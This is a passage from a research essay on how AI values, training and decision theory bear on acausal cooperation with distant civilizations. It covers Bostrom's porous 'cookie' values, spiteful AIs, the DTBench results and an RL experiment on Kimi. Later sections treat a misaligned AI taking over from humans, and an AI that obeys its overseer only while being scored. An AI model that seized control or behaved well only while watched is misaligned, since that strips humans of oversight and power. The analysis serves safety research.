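An AI that only completes bounded tasks has a similar limitation. If its only goal is to translate a contract correctly by Friday, it does care about the state of the world, but only a tiny part of it, and it has no goals after Friday.

Whether an AI that values a rule can gain from cooperation depends on whether it cares about others following the rule too. Honest strangers help an AI that wants there to be less lying, but not one that only wants never to lie itself. Oesterheld points out that people often have both attitudes. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, only 23.6% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. So most people's values probably have some part that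 could benefit from ECL. An AI with similarly mixed values could also benefit, unless one of its rules forbade the sacrifice that cooperation required, such as a rule against spending its owner's money on anything the owner hasn't approved.

### How far the concern has to reach

*Implications of ECL* tests whether an agent's values are universe-wide by supposing that its actions acausally affect an enormous number of worlds quite unlike its own. The values are universe-wide if most of the impact the agent cares about would then be in those worlds. For example, someone who wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is, has universe-wide values.

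Oesterheld imagines a civilization, the Namuhs, that nobody in our part of the multiverse can do anything for. The Namuhs are flourishing and more inclined than humans to think about problems like ECL. But they care only about other Namuhs, who couldn't exist under the physical laws here, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs. An AI that cared only about the people now living on Earth would be in much the same position, because no distant civilization can reach those people.

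An agent can pass the test even if it cares less about other regions than its own. Suppose A's AI values a unit elsewhere at a hundredth of a unit at home. In the favorable version of the example with a million AIs on each side, the net gain of 2 million units elsewhere would still be worth 20,000 units at home to it, and it gives up only 100. An upper limit on its concern for other regions would be a more serious obstacle. If everything outside its region could never matter more to it in total than 50 units at home, no number of civilizations would justify giving up 100.

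Finnveden thinks that most people have several kinds of values, only some of them universe-wide. His advice is meant for the universe-wide values, and a bargain between these and the person's other values can then determine what the person does. He hasn't worked out whether someone with such mixed values would have extra trouble influencing agents whose values are all universe-wide. He also warns that misaligned AIs may not have universe-wide values by default.

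### Values that others can guess and serve

A very simple goal can still be hard for strangers to guess. The standard example of an arbitrary AI goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Any advanced civilization could make paperclips for an AI with this goal, but Oesterheld expects hardly any agents to hold it, so few strangers would think to make them.

The values of evolved beings are difficult to get right because the details matter. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, in that leaving out one small part can ruin the result. If an AI knew everything about human values except that people get bored, it might fill the universe with endless repetitions of a single perfect experience. Oesterheld agrees up to a point, but he thinks such a universe would still be far better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own values may influence this judgment. He adds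 that cooperators don't need to satisfy one particular set of values. A civilization that slightly misjudges what one species wants will benefit a slightly different one if the values of evolved agents lie close together, but it may benefit nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters.

People's preferences also depend on distance. Someone may favor legalizing cannabis but be uncomfortable if her daughter smokes it regularly. Oesterheld calls these her far and near values, and only the far ones matter to ECL, because strangers on other planets need to know what she wants to happen there. He worries that a civilization may give its AI mostly near values. An AI that had learned its users' everyday preferences in great detail might have no clear view on what should happen a billion light years away.

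Some agents are hard to help because outsiders can add little to what they already do for themselves. Oesterheld imagines civilizations of superb mathematicians who want only new and interesting mathematics. Outsiders don't know what has already been proved there and are unlikely to discover anything the mathematicians wouldn't find on their own. An AI that wants there to be more happy beings is much easier to help, because anyone with spare resources can create some.

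### The shape of the AI's values

In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen rules one universe and wants only paperclips, while a king rules another and wants only staples. Each has 100 tons of steel, and they use the same decision procedure. Whether they should share depends on how the value of the steel to each of them rises with the amount used. These are my figures for the queen, and the king's are the same:

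| Value to the queen of the steel made into paperclips | Both rulers make only their own product | Both split their steel equally between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the steel used | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of the steel used in each universe, added up | 10 | 14.1 |
| Square root of the total steel used in both universes | 10 | 10 |
| Square of the steel used in each universe, added up | 10,000 | 5,000 |

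The first row is Oesterheld's original case, where even perfect correlation gives the rulers no reason to share. The last row resembles his variant in which the rulers become more efficient as they produce more, so they should specialize. Sharing helps only in the second row, where the queen would rather have some paperclips in both universes than all of them in one.

Diminishing returns are therefore not enough by themselves. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), another Forethought publication, proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to make misaligned AIs accept modest payments from humans instead of attempting a takeover. It suggests the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*) as an ideal, where *w* is the AI's own wealth and *α* sets how quickly extra money loses value. With *α* at 0.01, the AI would choose a 51% chance of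 about $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe. But distant civilizations can't add to an AI's wealth, so an AI like this could be easy for humans to bargain with and still have no reason to take part in ECL, unless it also cared about what happens elsewhere.

Oesterheld expects exact conflicts like the one between the two rulers to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others. Having several aims also makes cooperation easier, because many aims are compatible. The citizens of a society can be both happy and virtuous, for example, whereas one piece of steel can't be made into both a paperclip and a staple. If several agents all want knowledge, fun, happiness and technology, they may get more of everything if each produces what it is best at producing.

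### Spite and refusal to compromise

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. It might want to harm everyone, only those who have wronged it, or only members of a particular group. They focus mainly on ordinary conflict between AIs that can affect each other. A spiteful AI is less deterred by the damage from a fight, because its opponent suffers too, and it values winning more, because its opponent ends up with less.

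Spite also makes ECL harder to justify. Suppose A's AI subtracts *s* units from its own score for every unit that B gets. Helping then means losing 100 units and also seeing B gain 300, so the condition for helping becomes

*p* − *q* > (1 + 3*s*) / (3 + *s*).

Without spite, the threshold is about 33 percentage points, as before. It rises to 50 if *s* is 0.2 and to about 71 if *s* is 0.5. If *s* is 1, even perfect correlation is not enough for the AI to cooperate. If the AI instead has a little goodwill and adds 0.2 for every unit B gets, the threshold falls to about 14 points.

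Macé and colleagues describe several ways training could make an AI spiteful. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest against its rivals, an AI gains as much from hurting a rival as from doing better itself. A reputation for vengefulness can also make other agents give in. An AI that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Spite may also arise because something the AI learned generalizes badly. The proposed remedies include judging AIs by absolute scores, using fewer zero-sum games and filtering the human examples. Macé and colleagues concentrate on preferences because agents tend to preserve them, but they aren't confident that developers can shape the preferences of an AI that turns out misaligned. They also want AIs to be able to punish uncooperative behavior, but nobody yet has a good test for telling deserved punishment from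 spite. Rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they consider less spiteful, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

An AI could also refuse to compromise without wishing anyone harm. Finnveden lists "value-based unwillingness to compromise" alongside spite as a trait that developers might try to avoid. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, for example, Bostrom (2014) imagines a paperclip maximizer that values only paperclips it has caused to exist. It might know that a distant civilization would make trillions of paperclips in exchange for a small favor, and still have no interest in the deal.

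### Bostrom's cookies

Bostrom suggests giving an AI an extra value that would make the AI easy to trade with, in case its developers fail to give it the values they intended. He calls such a value porous, because it extends over a huge volume but leaves nearly all of it free for other purposes. For instance, the AI might want every Hubble volume (roughly, every region the size of the observable universe) to contain at least one "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't make cookies in distant regions itself, but AIs there could do so with very few resources. In return, it would let those AIs influence what it does in its own region. This would be acausal trade rather than ECL.

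He combines the two values like this, when *U*₁ is not negative:

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂) + *εU*₂.

*U*₁ measures whatever else the AI wants, and *U*₂ measures the porous value on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *γ* sets how much cookies matter, and the tiny *ε* keeps the AI interested in them even if *U*₁ is zero. Because *U*₂ multiplies *U*₁, the AI still cares about cookies when *U*₁ becomes very large.

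Suppose the AI is a paperclip maximizer with 10¹¹ galaxies, *γ* is 0.1, and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. Persuading another 1% of them to build one multiplies the AI's utility by about 1.001, so it would give up as much as a thousandth of its galaxies, which is 10⁸. Bostrom says 10⁹, which seems to be a slip. He then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of this surplus, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight among those AIs. Humans would still get 100 galaxies (1,000 on Bostrom's figure), which is plenty for anyone whose wants are limited. The local AI would deliver this help and can find out what the particular people on Earth need, even if distant AIs know nothing about them.

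The cookie is hard to design because it must be easy for humans to specify and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for another human-level civilization to find. Bostrom thinks a somewhat obscure Schelling point might work, since a superintelligence would have the resources to build a septillion different files to be sure of including the right one.

Deciding how to count the cookies is no easier. If the AI cares about the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, nothing those superintelligences do will noticeably change that fraction. If it cares about the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie, they can gain influence by copying themselves, and could waste as many resources on this as they stand to gain. Counting only superintelligences that arose independently would remove that incentive, but might give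 them a reason to stop others from arising.

If too many AIs build cookies, each one's share of influence falls until it is worth no more than the cookie, so Bostrom would count only the *N* closest AIs. If many AIs *want* cookies, the right kind may exist anyway, and each AI can leave the others to trade for them. He would therefore count only cookies built specifically to trade with this AI. That requires programming the AI with a definition of what would have happened otherwise.

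All of this depends on acausal trade generally working out well. Bostrom presents the approach as a second-best option that might be easier to build than an AI with the right values, but each fix adds another concept that developers would have to define in code. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) still lists porous values, an absence of spite and diminishing returns to resources among the traits that might improve a misaligned AI's dealings with others.

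### Several values instead of one

Bostrom more broadly suggests utility diversification, which means giving an AI a mixture of plausible values instead of only one. If a small fraction of the universe could provide what people want, it matters more that the AI gives their values *some* weight than that it excludes other values.

The case is weaker for values that are never satisfied. A hedonistic utilitarian thinks that another happy mind is worth just as much when ten billion already exist, so she loses a tenth of the total if a tenth of the resources go to something she considers worthless. Bostrom replies that one object can often serve two values. Suppose people want the universe to contain duck-like things but don't know whether this means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like ducks. If they pick one meaning at random, they have a 50% chance of getting nothing they value.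 An AI that values both might find a design that does nearly as well on each. (Bostrom adds that it probably wouldn't be a duck.)

Giving an AI a mixture of values should make it a better partner in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) if distant civilizations already hold some of those values and know how to promote them. Mixing values does not help with concepts that nobody knows how to define, however, and Bostrom warns against including any value that might be evil.

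### Beliefs about places nobody can see

An AI with suitable values will still do nothing for distant civilizations if it doesn't believe they exist. If it accepts only what it can confirm with its instruments, it has no reason to consider ECL. It could have a reason if it accepts a physical theory because the theory explains its observations, and then also accepts what the theory implies about regions it can't observe. Oesterheld mentions that developers could try to make sure an AI can infer the existence of universes it can't observe.

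Oesterheld notes that when a belief makes no testable prediction, there may be no practical difference between it and a preference. An AI that is certain no other civilizations exist will keep its 100 units, and so will an AI that doesn't care about them. If the first AI is wrong, it can't find out through any experiment on those distant civilizations.

Oesterheld argues that an agent unsure whether the universe is large should still choose mostly as if it is. This applies even at very low confidence. A one-in-a-million chance of a universe with 10¹⁵ civilizations gives an expected number of a billion. For an AI that adds up value everywhere, such universes will dominate the decision unless its prior makes them less likely as fast as they get bigger. Some priors rule them out entirely. Bostrom therefore suggests mixing several priors, so that no important hypothesis starts with a probability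 of zero. A superintelligence with plenty of data would lose little by starting with slightly worse odds on the truth, but it could never learn something its prior had ruled out. The prior matters much more for regions that no data can reach, so two AIs that agree about everything they have observed could still disagree about which distant civilizations count.

An AI can also believe in too many worlds. Under modal realism, every possible world is as real as this one. Oesterheld points out that everything then happens somewhere regardless of what anyone does, so no action seems better than any other. If an AI takes unobservable worlds seriously, agents in those worlds may also be able to manipulate its beliefs.

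### Whether it still matters what the AI values

If all cooperating AIs end up maximizing the same compromise utility function, the values their developers give them might seem irrelevant. With the right decision theory, a paperclip maximizer and an AI that wanted to reduce suffering would both adopt the compromise.

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning is unsound, because each AI's original values help to determine the compromise. If there are *m* equally powerful civilizations, a civilization that gives its AI the right values decides what one AI pursues without ECL. With ECL, it shifts the compromise by only 1/*m*, but *m* AIs follow that compromise, so its total influence is the same. For example, if there are 1,000 civilizations with 100 units of resources each, its values get either 100 units at home or a tenth of a unit from each of the 1,000 AIs. Gains from trade can make the second option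 more valuable. If the civilization builds a paperclip maximizer by mistake, the tenth of a unit from each AI goes to paperclips instead.

He isn't sure this settles the matter. Even if every AI wanted paperclips, perhaps they would all recognize that other values had originally held all the power, and give those values more weight. He is also somewhat drawn to the idea that giving a cooperating AI the right values only moves power from one cooperator to another. But he calls these intuitions rather than arguments, and doesn't think they should affect anyone's priorities yet.

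The first intuition would make sense if the AIs were updateless and judged policies as if they didn't yet know which values they would end up with. They might then want any AI to look after the values of the civilization that built it. But an AI that reasons from its actual position will see that its builders have lost control and have nothing left to offer, so it has no such reason to give their values extra weight.

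## How does training shape an AI's decision procedure?

Every AI in the examples so far has come with a decision theory, but nobody writes one into a present-day model. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, including plenty of argument about Newcomb's problem. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. As a by-product, both stages shape how the model behaves when its choice is evidence about someone else's, and its developers may never have considered that behavior.

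### Who keeps the score

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied an agent whose only goal is a high score from an overseer, which could be a person or software. He intended this as a simplified model of reinforcement learning. The overseer scores each action by estimating how much good it did. The agent uses one decision theory to look for the action with the highest expected score, and the overseer's estimates have another built in.

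Let *U* be the amount of good, *a* the action, and *o* whatever the overseer observes afterwards. She can calculate the score in either of these ways:

- EDT: E[*U* | *a*, *o*]
- CDT: E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*]

The expression do(*a*) treats the action as if someone outside the system had set it to *a*, so the action carries no information about its usual causes.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer scores the agent by counting the money afterwards, her own decision theory doesn't affect the score. A CDT agent expects a higher score from taking both boxes, and an EDT agent expects a higher score from taking only one.

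Now suppose someone invests the money out of sight, so the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she uses EDT, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A CDT agent that knows this takes one box, because its choice *causes* the score. If she uses CDT, she thinks the million is equally likely to be there whatever the agent does. She therefore gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, so even an EDT agent takes both.

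| What the overseer sees | A CDT agent takes | An EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the choice, which she scores by EDT | One box | One box |
| Only the choice, which she scores by CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

For ECL, the overseer's decision theory would determine what the AI does, since she can never see what a distant civilization did. Oesterheld gives correlation with distant agents as an example of a case where the overseer can judge only the action. In the example with 100 units on each side, an EDT overseer who thought that helping raised the chance of help from 30% to 70% would score helping at 210 and keeping at 190. A CDT overseer would score keeping higher than helping by 100. An AI that cares only about its score has nothing to gain from distant civilizations, but it would still help them if its overseer scored helping higher.

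Once the agent has taken one box, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that the box probably contains a million, so the EDT formula gives her the most accurate estimate of what happened. But if she uses it for the score, she encourages the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. She has to choose between scoring accurately and encouraging the choices she sees as correct, and Oesterheld thinks she might well prefer the latter.

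Developers who want the overseer's decision theory to guide the agent should have her score each action before she sees any results. Her scores will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. If she looks at both the action and the results, the agent's decision theory has to match hers.

The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already follows CDT or EDT. It also leaves out dependence between two agents due to their running the same program, because standard causal diagrams can't represent it, though Oesterheld expects the results to carry over. A more serious limitation for advanced AI is the assumption that the agent wants a high score. An AI that came to want something else during training might follow the overseer's decision theory only while she was scoring it.

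### What the algorithm gives credit to

Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, reinforcement learning algorithms follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) partly answered this question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They studied environments where the reward depends on both the action the agent takes and its policy, meaning its probability of taking each action.

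One example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which one it picked, so they treat it the same every day, and the careful days go better. But if other drivers know the car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often, and its journeys take much longer than the random trials suggested.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *c* that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The opaque box holds 10 when it is full, and the transparent one always holds 5. The expected rewards are:

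- for taking one box, 10*c*
- for taking both, 10*c* + 5
- for the policy as a whole, 5 + 5*c*

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. But at any given *c*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. An algorithm that shifts toward the action with the higher average reward therefore moves toward always taking both boxes, which earns only 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that algorithms of this kind can only settle on a ratifiable policy, one where each action the agent takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. If another action were better, the agent would eventually learn this and switch. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and that its estimates become accurate. An agent that stopped experimenting early could keep taking one box forever, because it would never find out that taking both pays more. When two players share a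 policy, it is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both to follow it. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that keeps experimenting can therefore only settle on defection.

Some agents never settle on one strategy. Bell and colleagues simulated agents playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move as often as the agent does. The penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The agents kept switching from one favored move to another, in longer and longer cycles.

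Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce CDT agents. Suppose an algorithm compares whole policies instead of single actions. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, taking one box 60% of the time earns 8 on average, while taking one box 40% of the time earns 7. The algorithm keeps the first policy, and repeated comparisons like this lead it to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learn this way usually end up choosing as EDT recommends.

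What the predictor foresees also matters. If it predicts the action itself and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning task in which taking one box pays more. This may be why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) got a different result in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their unmodified algorithms reached the solution that maximizes expected utility, which in discussions of Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box.

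Software makes it easy to build predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that contain their own copy of the agent. The environment can train the copy on an invented history, such as one in which every reward was zero, and base the real agent's rewards on what the copy does. According to the paper, one-boxing is clearly the optimal strategy in this version of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues agree that one-boxing earns the most, but an agent that learns from the rewards of single actions may still never adopt it.

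### Understanding a theory and agreeing with it

DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tests what models know about decision theory and which theory they favor. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI models, reports that 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. A typical question of this kind describes a situation and asks what CDT would recommend. Random guessing scores 40%, and because a second expert checked every answer, the team believes the highest achievable score is at or close to 100%.

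The other 130 questions are about the model's own attitude and have no correct answers. One describes a 2013 survey of users of the internet forum LessWrong, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The model then has to say whether, given this information, it agrees more with EDT or CDT. Separating knowledge from attitude makes it easier to tell whether a model that recommends defecting against a twin prefers CDT or has misunderstood the situation.

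Oesterheld and colleagues published the first benchmark results in December 2024. According to a summary in *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, models that knew more about decision theory or did better on general tests were more likely to take one box. The trend has continued with newer models. Across all the models the benchmark's developers have tested, the correlation between knowledge of decision theory and preference for EDT's answers is about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

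It's unclear why more capable models lean further toward EDT. All models might have the same leaning, with the better ones making fewer mistakes when they apply it. But among models that understood a particular scenario equally well, the generally more capable ones still leaned further toward EDT. Another possibility is that developers train on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, or from people influenced by it.

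Anthropic included DTBench in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4.7 and found the same trend among its own models. The attitude score is an imperfect measure of how much a model favors EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all the questions, so a high score is consistent with either theory. Some questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program written by its user, Alice, will produce an agent that acts more like CDT recommends than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who preferred EDT could easily agree that the assistant has no such duty.

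Most of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT are not evidence that it follows FDT, although some readers took them that way. One of the benchmark's developers reviewed these answers and set aside 16 that came from questions with a confounding factor like the one in Alice's case. Of the other 17 answers, 13 were on questions where EDT and FDT agree, and only two were on questions where updateless theories such as FDT clearly differ from ordinary EDT.

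When asked directly, however, recent models do tend to name FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it in 100 of 100 samples. One reader suspected that the models chose FDT to please the user, since people who bring up such a niche topic usually favor it.

Models also don't always choose consistently with a theory. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took one box in the standard problem. A second version replaced the $1 million with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so even EDT recommends taking both. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95%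 of the time.

DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box. Claude also kept taking one box because it thought the logical structure of the problem was the same, but it admitted that the size of the prize had been part of the appeal. An EDT agent facing a 99% predictor ought to switch, although the post treats switching as less principled. The models that kept taking one box may have been following a rule that good reasoners do so, without checking whether their reasons still applied.

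### Training Kimi against itself

Oesterheld and colleagues asked in 2024 whether training a language model in Newcomb-like situations would incline it toward CDT in general, including on abstract questions. The Kimi experiment was a first attempt to find out. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two vendors at a one-day fair sell the same goods, and each has to decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. Both vendors are instances of the same model reading the same instructions.

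Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. In some versions, the lone defector got 10 points instead of 2. The prompts avoided words such as "cooperate", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. If *c* is the share of answers that cooperate, then in a large group

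- cooperating earns *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1
- defecting earns 2*c*
- the average answer earns *c*.

The training algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. For example, if 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.8, a defector earns 1.8 and the average is 0.9. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever share of the answers cooperates, and slightly more in a group of 16, because no answer plays against itself. Defection therefore spreads until hardly any answers cooperate, and the average score falls to about 0, wherever it started.

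Some readers thought that an algorithm that lowers its own average reward must be broken. The experimenters replied that standard algorithms improve a policy against opponents that stay fixed. Against players who cooperate 90% of the time, always defecting earns 1.8, while cooperating as often as they do earns 0.9. But the opponents here are copies, so they cooperate less as the policy shifts toward defection, and the average reward falls. Bell and colleagues had covered algorithms that estimate the value of each action, but not policy-gradient methods like this one, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Both kinds favor defection for the same reason. All 16 answers come from the same version of the model, so they share the same *c*, and the algorithm can compare only the actions taken.

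None of this was surprising, and the experimenters were more interested in whether the training would change Kimi's views. Kimi writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and the algorithm reinforces the reasoning along with the choice. Answers in which Kimi argues from CDT and defects become more likely, and answers in which it argues from the similarity of the two players and cooperates become less likely.

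After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked an open question. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while another 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract questions. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the knowledge questions correctly, so it hadn't simply forgotten what the theories say.

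Training gave Kimi a more favorable attitude toward CDT, but the wording of a question could weaken or even reverse that attitude. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational when asked. After training, it said so in 18 out of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times both before and after training. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to conclude again that cooperation is rational. On the question about the LessWrong survey, the share of answers favoring CDT rose from 12% to 25%, so most still favored EDT.

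The experimenters stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it as easily as they could, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models on anything so similar to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with several interacting models would push toward CDT less strongly and less consistently, although models might receive far more of that training. Developers might also easily reverse the effect by training for the attitudes they want. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice. They propose that one team try to produce it through realistic training while another looks for ways to prevent it.

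### Whether defecting was a mistake

Several readers who generally favor FDT thought it probably recommends defection in this setting too. If they are right, Kimi learned to defect where FDT also recommends defecting, and its move toward CDT may only reflect how often people associate CDT with defection.

This objection may rest on how the algorithm rewards answers. An answer gains only by scoring above the group's average, and none does if all 16 cooperate or all 16 defect. Cooperating as a group therefore earns no reinforcement, so an agent that cared about being reinforced would have no reason to cooperate even if it chose for the whole group. The prompts, however, mentioned only points. An FDT agent that wanted points and could set *c* for itself and its copy would choose 100%, because the average answer earns *c*. One reader suggested repeating the experiment with the scoring fully explained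 in the prompt.

EDT's recommendation isn't obvious either. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two instances with the same prompt may choose differently even though they have the same probability of cooperating. Kimi's choice is evidence about its copy's only insofar as it tells Kimi something about that shared probability. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if Kimi's cooperation raises the chance that its copy cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. Whether it does depends on what Kimi believed about *c* beforehand:

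| Kimi's belief about *c* | Chance that the copy cooperates if Kimi does | Chance if Kimi defects | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, with the extremes more likely (a Jeffreys prior) | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
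| Exactly 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The last row would also apply to a model that had measured its own cooperation rate precisely, whatever the rate was. As with the postal worker's forecast, the model would learn nothing new about the other player from its own choice, so an ordinary EDT agent would defect. Developers routinely run such measurements, and a model might read the results.

If even exact copies can correlate this weakly, it's hard to be confident that AIs built by different species would correlate strongly. An updateless agent would have less trouble because it could choose its cooperation rate as a policy and ignore what it had since learned about its own habits.

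### From answers to conduct

The trend on DTBench seems to conflict with the Kimi result. If reinforcement learning among copies pushes models toward CDT, and companies train their strongest models with the most reinforcement learning, those models should favor CDT, but they favor it least. One of the benchmark's developers takes this as evidence that companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. Another reader thought models might learn to act on CDT while claiming to favor something else, and called for a benchmark of how models behave in actual decisions.

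Kimi's written reasoning is another reason to distinguish attitudes from conduct. At the first step of training, in the two-stall version, the reasoning started with an argument that slashing the price was the dominant strategy, then switched to holding the price because the other vendor would reason identically. But it also included the remark that people often design puzzles like this to elicit cooperation with a copy. Kimi's cooperation may therefore have been partly a guess about the expected answer, which would give it no reason to cooperate in a real dilemma.

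A model's behavior toward its copies is also limited evidence about ECL. Instances of one model often work on the same task for the same user, so a company might train them to cooperate for practical reasons, for example by rewarding each instance for its team's total score. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, two cooperators get 2 points in total, a mixed pair gets 1, and two defectors get 0. An instance therefore adds 1 point by cooperating, whatever the other does. Training would favor cooperation, but the model might learn nothing about treating its choice as evidence, because even a CDT agent cooperates if it wants the total to be high.

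Readers of the research note disagreed about what this sort of training would produce. One expected companies to have strong commercial reasons to build AIs that coordinate well with one another, but no reason to go beyond what a CDT agent would choose if it could rewrite itself. Such an AI would cooperate with its later copies but not with a distant civilization. Another reader thought this unlikely. In a model's training text, the arguments for cooperating with a copy come mostly from EDT, FDT and similar theories, so rewarding cooperation should push the model toward those theories, just as rewarding defection pushed Kimi toward CDT. The first reader replied that a model could just as easily learn a simpler rule, such as considering each problem from its developer's point of view.

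This disagreement matters a great deal for a much more capable successor, which might work out its own decision theory or design the next system. If Finnveden is right about handovers, an EDT agent could pass on a willingness to help distant civilizations, while a CDT agent would not. Tests against copies could easily miss this difference, because both successors would cooperate with later copies of themselves. Developers could ask a model what it would do for a civilization it can never reach, but they would have to score the answer without seeing any result. Their own decision theory would then determine which answer they rewarded.

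## What if the AI turns out misaligned?

Training could give an AI a decision theory that favors cooperating with distant civilizations but still leave it misaligned, with values that differ greatly from those its makers intended. (An AI that serves the strange values of its alien makers counts as aligned.) If a misaligned AI took control from humans, its decision theory could still affect how it treated them and anyone else within its reach.

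### Why it might leave humans a solar system

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has taken over. It could spare humanity and lose very little, since, as Finnveden points out in Forethought's *Project Ideas*, the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources in the accessible universe. He thinks the AI could probably also use few resources to build a surveillance system that kept humans from competing with it without making them much less happy. But the humans it has defeated have nothing to offer in return, so an AI whose only goal is making paperclips needs some other reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources.

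Distant civilizations could give a misaligned AI a reason to spare humanity. Suppose the AI values paperclips, and some of these civilizations care about what happens to beings like us and could easily make paperclips where they are. By sparing humanity, the AI gives them something they want. If their decisions are correlated with the AI's, its choice to spare us is evidence that they make paperclips in return.

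In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden adds the condition that someone out there must have universe-wide values that favor preserving distant civilizations like ours over everything else the AI could do with the same resources. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because general benevolence isn't enough. Suppose the solar system could support either ten billion humans or a trillion happier digital minds. A civilization of hedonistic utilitarians would wish humans well but ask the AI for the digital minds, while one that thinks nobody should lose their home would ask it to spare the humans.

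Finnveden nevertheless thinks trade with distant civilizations is reasonably likely to save humanity. This is less likely if the AI would have to give up more to spare humans, for instance because it wants to harm them or cares a lot about what happens on Earth in the next few years. Even without such trade, the AI might spare humans because it cares slightly about them getting what they want. Finnveden suggests that an AI with some sense of justice might be better disposed toward people who had taken AI welfare seriously.

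People also disagree about how much such slight kindness would be worth. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter imagines alien creatures who wonder whether the humans approaching them will kill them. One creature hopes to survive because humans gain nothing from killing them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice. The commenter asks whether someone trying to help such creatures might do something they consider as bad as death. The same question arises if a distant civilization trades for humanity's survival, because the AI then has to satisfy that civilization's idea of survival. Some civilizations might be content with a detailed record of human culture.

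### Humans who pay for other humans

Other humans might be more likely to want what humans want. In a large enough universe, some civilizations very much like ours keep control of their AIs. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that these civilizations could use simulations to give unaligned AIs a reason to spare the others. He traces the general idea to Rolf Nelson's 2007 post on the SL4 message board, and Bostrom briefly discusses it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

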